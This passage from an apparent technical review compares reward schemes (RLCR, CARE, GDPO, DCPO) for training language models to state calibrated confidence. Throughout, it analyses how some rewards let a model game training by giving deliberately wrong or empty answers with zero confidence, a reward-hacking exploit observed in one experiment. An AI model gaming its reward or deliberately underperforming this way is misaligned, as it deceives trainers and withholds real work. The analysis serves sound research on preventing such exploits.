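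On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Many of the training questions lacked the necessary paragraphs, so the model's chance of success must often have been below 0.65. One likely reason it did not collapse is that only the prompt for the artificial task suggested the escape. On HotpotQA the model would have had to discover it, starting from high confidence, where right answers earn much more than wrong ones.

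### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

The main experiments started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO with 32 responses per question. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, only the reward kept the model from drifting into strange behaviour.

In the RLCR experiments, one model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. A third of the questions had one relevant paragraph removed and another third had both removed, so the model had to learn to notice missing evidence.

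The experiments compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with a second 7B model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. This classifier completely separates quality from confidence because each has its own network, but it doubles the number of large models to train and run. The "new tasks" columns are averages over six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

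| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | With classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
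| | With classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| | RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on both kinds of question with almost no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference on HotpotQA is well within the roughly 3-point margin of error. Later tests have found larger losses. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), for example, accuracy under RLCR peaked around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving.

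Much of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA came from a more realistic overall level of confidence. A model that is right 62% of the time and states a confidence of 0.62 for every answer has a Brier score of 0.24 (own calculation). The model trained only for correctness scored 0.37 and the RLCR model scored 0.21, so a model could get most of the improvement without telling right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model did learn to tell them apart to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69. Its stated confidences covered the full range, while those of the correctness-only model were nearly all above 0.9.

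In mathematics, the separate classifier was better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. Their ECE was the same, so comparing calibration alone would miss this advantage. On new tasks, RLCR's confidence was more informative than the classifier's. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model can use what it learned from solving the problem, and that its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its answers improve.

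Two other models gave mixed results on HotpotQA. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B. AUROC reached just 0.58 for both, so the near-perfect calibration of Qwen2.5-7B may not be typical.

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT EECS, the university department that announced the work, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%. That matches the best case, HotpotQA, where ECE fell by 92% compared with correctness-only training. It fell by 62% in mathematics and by about half on new tasks (own calculations). In the abstract on ICLR's listing, Damani and colleagues claim "no loss in accuracy" even on new tasks. In another version of the abstract, they claim only strong accuracy, which fits the mathematics models' results better.

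### Calibration on new tasks

Qwen2.5-7B's average ECE on new tasks was 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics without the warm-up. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, both trained on HotpotQA, did slightly better, at 0.20 and 0.17. These averages can combine overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained on HotpotQA got 12% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it got 91% right, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on SimpleQA and underconfident at every level on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 0.46 on the first and about 0.61 on the second (own calculation), a much smaller difference than that in accuracy.

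Correctness-only training looked better calibrated than RLCR on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues call this a coincidence, because that model states high confidence everywhere and happens to be right about 90% of the time on this set. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR. RLCR's ability to rank answers by confidence thus carried over to CommonsenseQA better than its overall confidence level did, and an adjustment fitted on a few labelled questions could correct that level.

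Part of the problem may be how training judged the answers. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the reference text exactly. The reference for the question about Jacques Sernas is "Lithuanian-born French", so "French" counts as wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, tested the published RLCR model on HotpotQA with a language model as judge and measured 86.1% accuracy, compared with 62.1% under exact matching. An average confidence near 0.62 is well calibrated under exact matching but more than 20 points too low under the language model judge (own calculation). RLCR trains a model to predict whether its answer will pass the check used in training, which may be stricter than the standard its users apply.

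Without a warm-up, the written analyses of mathematics problems were generic and seldom referred to particular steps. Damani and colleagues therefore had the larger model DeepSeek-R1 analyze 500 of the base model's solutions, then fine-tuned the base model on the results before reinforcement learning. This warm-up lowered the average ECE to 0.18 and raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, level with the classifier, but accuracy on new tasks dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

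They found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an apparently random number as its final answer. This may be because every problem in its reinforcement learning had a numerical answer, which is a simpler explanation than deliberate error. Telling the model in the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers in the final answer raised accuracy to 49.8%. ECE then rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, so some of the apparent gain in calibration had depended on these arbitrary answers.

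### What the analysis and the joint reward contribute

RLCR gives the model a new reward and also has it write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested the models trained on HotpotQA with and without the written uncertainty analysis.

| Model | Analysis | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, new tasks |
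|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Writing an analysis helped both models somewhat and more than doubled the output length on HotpotQA. But the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training, so the third row doesn't show how well a model trained without them would do.

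Another test suggests that the analysis helps in judging whether an answer is correct. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness, some from the correctness-only model's output and others from RLCR's output with the confidence number removed. Among classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, those that used RLCR's output did better. At 7 billion parameters there was little difference, probably because a larger classifier can find the weak points in a solution without the analysis.

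They also trained the correctness-only model further on the Brier term alone. When they applied this term to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero as the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This is direct evidence of the exploit on real questions, but only for a reward with no correctness term and no KL penalty.

When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier term only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning both skills together may help each, or that a model already trained on correctness is a poor starting point because its outputs have become too uniform. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, since RLCR started from the base model. Rewarding Doubt also left the answers alone and still discriminated well on TriviaQA, so separate training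 does not always produce uninformative confidence.

After RLCR training, the model's stated confidence can also be used to improve its answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This beat a plain majority vote on average over seven datasets. They also added up the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question, which should total no more than 1. The total stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on new tasks, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers.

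### Rewards that compare answers across questions

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but it gives very little extra reward for distinguishing between similar ones. Suppose half of a model's best answers are 96% likely to be right and the other half 92%, and the model writes 0.94 for all of them. A user who tolerates 5% errors can't accept any of these answers, since 6% of them are wrong. If the model wrote 0.96 and 0.92 instead, the user could accept the half marked 0.96, but the average Brier score would improve by only 0.0004 (own calculation).

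Rodriguez and Rohrbach designed a method called CARE for users of this kind. They measure coverage, the largest share of answers a user can accept by setting a confidence threshold while keeping the error rate within a chosen tolerance. In their tests on mathematics, the published RLCR model had a coverage of 0.8% at a 5% tolerance. Its stated confidence was almost always a round value such as 0.8 or 0.9, so a user had very few thresholds to choose from. The correctness-only model used four different values on one of the test sets, and at least a third of its accepted answers were wrong at every threshold.

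They attribute the coarse confidence values to rewards that push each confidence towards 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer was right. This is true of a single answer, but over many similar answers, stating the true probability earns the best average Brier score. The small gain in reward from fine distinctions and the model's habit of writing round numbers explain the coarse values better.

CARE keeps a correctness reward and a Brier term and adds a coverage reward. It pools the answers to several questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the threshold τ that accepts as many as possible within the tolerance. Each answer then gets

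(2a − 1) × sign(q − τ) × (q − τ)²

This is positive for right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and negative for the opposite cases. Six invented answers show how it works (own calculation):

| Confidence | Answer | No errors tolerated (τ = 0.9) | 25% errors tolerated (τ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | +0.0025 | +0.1225 |
| 0.9 | Right | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0.8 | Wrong | +0.01 | −0.04 |
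| 0.7 | Right | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0.6 | Right | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | +0.25 | +0.04 |

The right answer with confidence 0.7 loses reward under the strict tolerance because a wrong answer with confidence 0.8 keeps the threshold above 0.7. If that wrong answer had a confidence of 0.5, the threshold would have been 0.6 and the answer at 0.7 would have earned a positive reward. Its Brier score would be the same in both cases. CARE averages this reward over seven tolerances from 0 to 25%.

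CONQORD also compares answers across prompts, but it relies on preference scores that may not be comparable between topics. CARE uses correctness, which means the same thing for every question. The comparison has to include answers to several questions. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach pooled the 32 answers to a single question, coverage at 5% was zero, while a pool of 384 answers to twelve questions gave 42.4%. Much larger pools that included answers from earlier in training also failed, probably because the older answers no longer reflected the current model.

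The coverage reward also shares CONQORD's weakness of pushing confidences towards 0 or 1. With the threshold held fixed, an answer that is more than 50% likely to be right earns the most at a confidence of 1, and any less likely answer earns the most at 0 (own derivation). Two diversity rewards counter this. One divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and favours confidences in bins with few answers. The other favours confidences that have few others in the pool within 0.01 of them. Neither depends on whether the answer is right, so they only spread the confidences out, and the other rewards have to put them in a sensible order.

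These additions can again give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that carelessly increasing the coverage reward can lead a model to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0. Their weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.1 for the Brier term and 0.1 for coverage. At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one for correctness, but 0.1 less on the Brier term and up to 0.2 less on coverage. That leaves a margin of at least 0.2, which doubling the coverage weight could eliminate (own calculation).

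### CARE's results with and without the Brier term

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kinds of data as RLCR. The table gives coverage at a 5% tolerance and accuracy.

| Training data | Test | RLCR coverage | CARE coverage | RLCR accuracy | CARE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| | New tasks | 4.9% | 15.9% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
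| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| | New tasks | 12.3% | 23.6% | 56.2% | 58.0% |

CARE's advantage over RLCR is largest at strict tolerances. In mathematics at a 30% tolerance, their coverage was nearly the same, at 91.4% for CARE and 91.2% for RLCR. At a 5% tolerance in mathematics, Damani and colleagues' separate classifier reached 33.6%, so using a second model also achieved much of CARE's gain over RLCR. On Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, CARE raised coverage at a 5% tolerance from zero to 58.2% on HotpotQA but only from zero to 0.7% in mathematics.

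Surprisingly, removing the Brier term while keeping the coverage and diversity rewards improved most measures. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 73.9%, although coverage at 5% fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. On new tasks, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.5%. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage (lower is better), improved slightly in both mathematics and the new tasks. When included, however, the Brier term contributed about twice as much to the advantages as the coverage rewards did in the first 50 training steps.

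However, coverage in mathematics at a 1% tolerance fell from 18.2% to 3.0% without the Brier term. This measure is fragile because a single confident error near the top of the ranking can eliminate most of the coverage. Even the full method had only 0.1% on one of the three mathematics sets, so the 18.2% average came almost entirely from the other two. Removing the coverage rewards instead reduced performance more, lowering coverage at a 5% tolerance to 16.3%.

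All of these measures depend on how confidence ranks the answers, whereas the Brier term also trains each stated confidence to match the probability that the answer is correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach don't report calibration for the version without this term. Even with it, CARE needs a correction fitted on labelled answers before its confidences can serve as probabilities. After Rodriguez and Rohrbach applied such a correction to both CARE and RLCR, CARE had the higher AUROC in mathematics, at 0.84 against 0.68, but RLCR had the lower ECE, at 0.087 against 0.125. On HotpotQA, CARE and RLCR had similar AUROCs, at 0.81 and 0.79, but RLCR again had the lower ECE, at 0.019 against 0.080.

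## Adding the rewards before or after normalisation: GRPO and GDPO

RLCR's guarantee against deliberate errors applies to rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. In the usual procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the trainer adds the Brier term to the correctness reward, then normalises the total by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A trainer could instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results, which changes how much the Brier term counts.

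### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model answers one question four times, with the confidences below. The table gives the advantages when the rewards are added before normalisation and when they are added after. All numbers under this heading and the next were calculated for this report.

| Answer | Confidence | RLCR reward | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
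|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +1.21 | +2 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.74 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.21 | −2 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.74 | 0 |

When the rewards are added first, the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 gets a clearly negative advantage. The low confidence was appropriate, but training makes the "0.1" less probable along with the answer, because both share one advantage. Training also makes the hesitant 0.5 on the second answer more probable. Correctness accounts for 95% of the variance in these four advantages, so the confidence tokens are trained almost entirely on correctness, even though the two rewards were defined separately.

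For the confidence tokens, this mostly adds noise rather than a wrong target. The answer is already fixed when the model writes its confidence, so the number it writes can't change whether the answer is right. Suppose that after a wrong answer the model writes 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The advantages are −0.74 and −1.21, so training pushes down the probability of both numbers. But the probabilities of all possible numbers must add up to 1, so only the difference between the advantages matters, and over many samples probability shifts from 0.5 to 0.1.

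By the same reasoning, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen confidence shifts all the advantages equally and leaves the average update unchanged. The group mean does depend on the chosen confidence, because it includes the answer's own reward, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this only scales the average update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. Because of the noise, the model needs more samples to learn what confidence to state.

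### How separate normalisation changes the weights

Normalising each reward first removes much of this noise. The correctness rewards become +1, +1, −1, −1 and the Brier terms become +1, −1, −1, +1, so the sums are 2, 0, −2, 0. Training no longer discourages the well-judged doubt in the fourth answer, but it also no longer reinforces the second answer, which was correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. Subtracting the mean gives the same result whether it is done before or after adding the rewards. Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 in this group and the Brier term has one of 0.12, so dividing each by its own standard deviation multiplies the relative weight of the Brier term by 0.5/0.12, or about 4.2. That is far above 1, the largest weight at which honest answers always earn more than deliberate errors. If the weight stayed at 4.2, an honest attempt would earn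 more than a deliberate error only when it was at least 76% likely to be right.

On a harder question, for example, three honest attempts each state a confidence of 0.3, and one of them is right. The fourth response is a deliberate error.

| Response | Confidence | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right | 0.3 | +1.71 | +0.03 |
| Honest, wrong | 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
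| Honest, wrong | 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| Deliberate error | 0 | −0.33 | +0.31 |

With separate normalisation, the deliberate error has a higher advantage than every other answer in the group, including the right one. The relative weight of the Brier term is about 2.3 here.

If every answer in a mixed group states the same confidence q, the relative weight is 1/|2q − 1|, which is never below 1. It is 1.1 for an overconfident model that always writes 0.95 and 5 for one that always writes 0.6, so the incentive gets worse as the model learns to express doubt. When q is below 0.5, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from the question. If the trainer adds the rewards before normalising them, right answers in such a group still have higher advantages than wrong ones.

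A smaller fixed weight on the normalised Brier term would not restore the original balance in every group, because the weight needed is 0.24 in the first group and 0.44 in the second, and it would keep changing during training. Ma and colleagues avoid the trade-off in DCPO, which also normalises the two rewards separately but applies each advantage only to its own tokens.

### GDPO: the case for normalising each reward separately

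Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose separate normalisation as a general method for training with several rewards. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sums over the whole training batch. The batch normalisation keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. It scales all the rewards by the same factor, so it can't restore their original balance.

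Liu and colleagues begin with the information that GRPO discards. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a total of 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other answer meets both requirements and earns 2, GRPO's advantages stay the same, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 and makes all the advantages somewhat smaller than in the tables above.) Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and find that GDPO produces far more, and that the gap grows with the number of answers or rewards.

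More distinct advantage values are not necessarily better. Adding two rewards with equal weights makes a point from one worth as much as a point from the other, whereas GDPO weights each reward according to how much it varies in the group. One example in the GDPO paper is also wrong. The paper says that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three answers if the first two met only the first requirement and the third met only the second. But each normalised reward is then the exact negative of the other, so GDPO's advantages are all zero, like GRPO's (own calculation). Under GDPO, the Brier term and the correctness reward cancel for the same reason when every answer states a confidence of 0.3.

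In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3, and the other was 1 when the output followed the required format. The table gives averages over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
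| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did best on both measures. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 points for format. The third row shows the risk of simply dropping the division, since a reward with a range of 6 can then outweigh one with a range of 1. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO enlarges the remaining differences, which gives the format reward more influence. That may be why ordinary GRPO learned the format, though Liu and colleagues attribute the failure in the third row more generally to unstable training.

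They also trained three models on mathematics with a correctness reward and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across five test sets, the models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. Their accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one (own count). GDPO's largest lead in accuracy was on the AIME competition problems, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so this lead came mostly from avoiding the drop in accuracy that occurred with GRPO. In programming, with a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were similar and the models trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs.

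None of these rewards concerned confidence, so the experiments don't test GDPO with a Brier term, but some of the results are still relevant to it. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and models maximised it within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. A Brier term can also be easy to earn, because a model can deliberately answer wrongly and state low confidence.

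Liu and colleagues' remedy was to give the length reward only for right answers, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%. The same remedy wouldn't work for confidence, because if the Brier term applied only to right answers, a confidence of 1 would always earn the most and stating doubt would never increase the reward (own derivation).

### How dividing by the standard deviation produces overconfidence

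Even with a single reward, the division can distort the confidence a model learns to state. Bereket and Leskovec studied this in tasks where the model predicts the probability of a random event, such as the result of an experiment. The prediction is the whole output, so there is no separate answer for the model to get wrong deliberately, and a proper scoring rule can serve as the only reward.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 0.7 in half of its responses and 0.9 in the other half. All responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. The table uses the Brier reward (own calculation).

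| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted only | Advantage of 0.9, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast of 0.7 has the higher average reward. A forecast of 0.9 scores higher more often, but only slightly, and it scores much lower when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these small gains as large as the big losses, so the forecast of 0.9 gets the higher average advantage. Training then moves the model from 0.7 towards 0.9.

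Bereket and Leskovec derive the general form. If r₁ and r₀ are the rewards for a forecast when the event happens and when it doesn't, μ₁ and μ₀ their averages over the model's forecasts, and σ₁ and σ₀ their typical standard deviations within a group, then the expected advantage in a large group is approximately

p × (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Without the two divisors, this would be the true advantage. When the model's forecasts concentrate above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

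*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. If outcome k has probability p_k and the rewards have standard deviation σ_k when it occurs, training with the division pushes the forecast towards probabilities proportional to p_k/σ_k instead of p_k. With several outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, but it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

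For two outcomes, their formula has a simple consequence. When the forecasts cluster closely around a value q, any smooth proper scoring rule gives σ₁/σ₀ = (1 − q)/q, and the target t that training aims at satisfies

t/(1 − t) = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

Training moves the model's stated odds towards the true odds multiplied by the odds it already states. With p = 0.7 and forecasts around 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and so on. Unless p is 0.5, the forecast keeps moving towards 0 or 1 (own derivation). Bereket and Leskovec expected overconfidence under other strictly proper rules but did not explain it formally. This derivation supports their expectation when forecasts are closely clustered.

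### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first used an artificial task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of positive outcomes. A minimal model chose among 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from a laboratory experiment, and the test used genes that were not in the training data. Both tasks used the logarithmic score as the reward. Besides GRPO and PPO, they tested RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other answers in the group as the baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

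| Training | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Removing the division repaired calibration on both tasks and left accuracy almost unchanged. On the artificial task, the model trained with GRPO ended up giving 0.99 to every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 to every other, as the odds formula implies. AUROC fell because a model that uses only two values can't rank cases that share a value. The gene result shows GRPO near its worst. Its validation reward had begun to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late stage to see where training would end up. Stopping earlier would have reduced the damage.

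Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched news articles and forecast real events. They trained it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without the division, using either the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward. Under both rewards, the division made both scores progressively worse during training, although the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often. The forecasts became too extreme, and most of the damage was to calibration rather than resolution.

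This problem is worse when every response in a group is scored against the same outcome, as in these experiments. A model that solves a mathematics problem several times usually gets a mix of right and wrong answers, so the standard deviation depends mainly on that mix and much less on whether any particular answer was right. But if the model always gives the same answer to a question, the whole group is right or wrong together. Across questions that the model can't tell apart, whether the group is right works like a random event, and dividing by the standard deviation should again favour extreme confidence (own derivation).

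RLCR's published results don't have this bias because Damani and colleagues trained without the division. They took the idea from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training forecasters, and suggested that it might help with examples where confidence is extremely wrong. Someone who reimplements RLCR with standard GRPO could therefore get more overconfidence than Damani and colleagues reported.

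*EmoCaliber* (2025) describes a possible case of this with stated confidence. It trains a model to recognise emotions in images and state its confidence. With standard GRPO, most of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Dropping the normalisation and switching to a logarithmic reward fixed this, but *EmoCaliber* made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

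### When small differences matter and when they are noise

Dropping the division ruined the format reward in Liu and colleagues' experiment but repaired calibration in the forecasting experiments. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences. It treats each reward as a true value plus noise, and concludes that the division helps when differences between rewards are reliable and hurts when the rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the rewards came from a learned reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

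Format is easy to check without error, so even a small difference in the format reward is meaningful. Confidence rewards within a group often differ only slightly, and those differences may mean little. Suppose four wrong answers have confidences of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. Their RLCR rewards differ by less than 0.005, but after division by the group's standard deviation the last answer has an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer among three right ones gets under correctness-only training (own calculation).

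The division can also cancel a deliberately chosen penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) examines an earlier method that gives the model a target confidence and penalises wrong answers more heavily when the target is higher. If a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the penalty does not affect its advantages after the division. With the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, two right and two wrong answers have rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1 at a target of 0.5, and 1, 1, −9 and −9 at 0.9. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases (own calculation). The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups with at least three different rewards, for example because one response abstains. The paper found that such groups were a small fraction of the total, and gives this as the reason the trained model hardly responded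 to the target. Its remedy is again to subtract the mean and skip the division.

### Replacing the outcome with a frequency

Another approach is to remove the randomness from the reward. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict a team's chance of winning during American football games. They report that scoring each forecast against the result of the game failed, because one result is a noisy target and the updates corrupted the model's reasoning. They therefore scored each forecast against how often teams in similar situations had won past games. They also kept the training signal away from the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without written reasoning or by masking the reasoning tokens. The version without written reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market.

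Replacing the result with the true win rate doesn't change which forecast is best, for the same reason that a calibrated judge can replace an answer key. But the reward no longer depends on which team won, so dividing by the standard deviation can't make a forecast of 0.9 score best (own derivation).

Noise alone probably doesn't explain why single results failed in the football experiment. Bereket and Leskovec obtained good forecasts from single outcomes once they dropped the division, as did Ye and colleagues. The win rate also limits what the model can learn. A simple table-based estimator reached the same Brier score as the trained model, and Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information that neither had. The method needs many past cases similar enough to count together, which are available for football but not for most questions people ask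 a language model.

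## Separate advantages for reasoning tokens and confidence tokens: DCPO

Normalising the correctness and confidence rewards separately and then adding the two advantages can reward deliberate errors. DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), which Ma and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead uses one advantage to train the reasoning and the answer, and the other to train only the confidence written after them.

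### Two rewards, two advantages and a mask

The model writes its reasoning and final answer, then a marker, then a confidence such as 0.83. Ma and colleagues sample eight such responses to each question and score each response twice. The quality reward a_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence reward is

c_i = −| q_i − t_i |, with t_i = λ × m + (1 − λ) × a_i

where q_i is the stated confidence and m is the share of the group's answers that are right. The target t_i thus mixes the answer's own correctness with the group's accuracy, and λ = 0.5 gives them equal weight.

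GRPO's usual formula then turns each reward into its own advantage, A_answer for the quality reward and A_conf for the confidence reward.

The training algorithm uses a mask to apply A_answer to the tokens before the marker and A_conf to the tokens after it. The table shows this for four invented answers to a hard question, one of which is right, so m = 0.25 (own calculation).

| Answer | Stated confidence | Target | Confidence reward | Advantage for reasoning and answer | Advantage for confidence |
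|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.625 | −0.175 | +1.73 | +0.23 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.125 | −0.475 | −0.58 | −1.61 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.125 | −0.175 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.125 | −0.025 | −0.58 | +1.15 |

DCPO makes the last response's wrong solution less probable and its confidence of 0.1 more probable. Under RLCR, the solution and the confidence would share one advantage. As in Rewarding Doubt, the confidence reward doesn't train the answer's tokens, so it gives no direct incentive for deliberate errors. DCPO therefore doesn't need RLCR's limit on the weight of the confidence term.

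If all eight answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, only the confidence trains, with a target of 1 or 0.

The printed formula divides each response's contribution by the length of the whole response, so a confidence token after a 3,000-token solution counts a tenth as much as one after a 300-token solution (own calculation). Harder problems usually need longer solutions, so confidence would train most slowly on the problems where models are most overconfident. Ma and colleagues don't discuss this side effect, which averaging over all tokens in the batch would avoid.

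Responses in the wrong format get a penalty of −1, and their share fell from 1.6% to about 0.2% within 40 training steps. Stating a confidence barely changed the output length, which averaged 1,292 tokens after DCPO and 1,300 after GRPO.

*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) uses the same two masked advantages but has the model write its confidence before the solution. The reader sees the confidence sooner, but it can't reflect mistakes made in the solution. A low confidence could also be self-fulfilling, if a model that has just written 0.1 then writes a less careful solution. Training the answer on correctness alone should discourage this. The problem can't occur in DCPO, because the model writes the answer before the confidence (own reasoning).

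### What the mixed target teaches

Ma and colleagues use the group's accuracy because a single outcome is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success. If a model gets a question right half the time, a single outcome has a variance of 0.25, while the average of eight has a variance of 0.03 (own calculation). Using the group's accuracy requires no extra sampling, since GRPO already samples the group. But it is the same for every answer in the group, so it can't teach the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Mixing the group's accuracy with the individual outcome is a compromise between the two.

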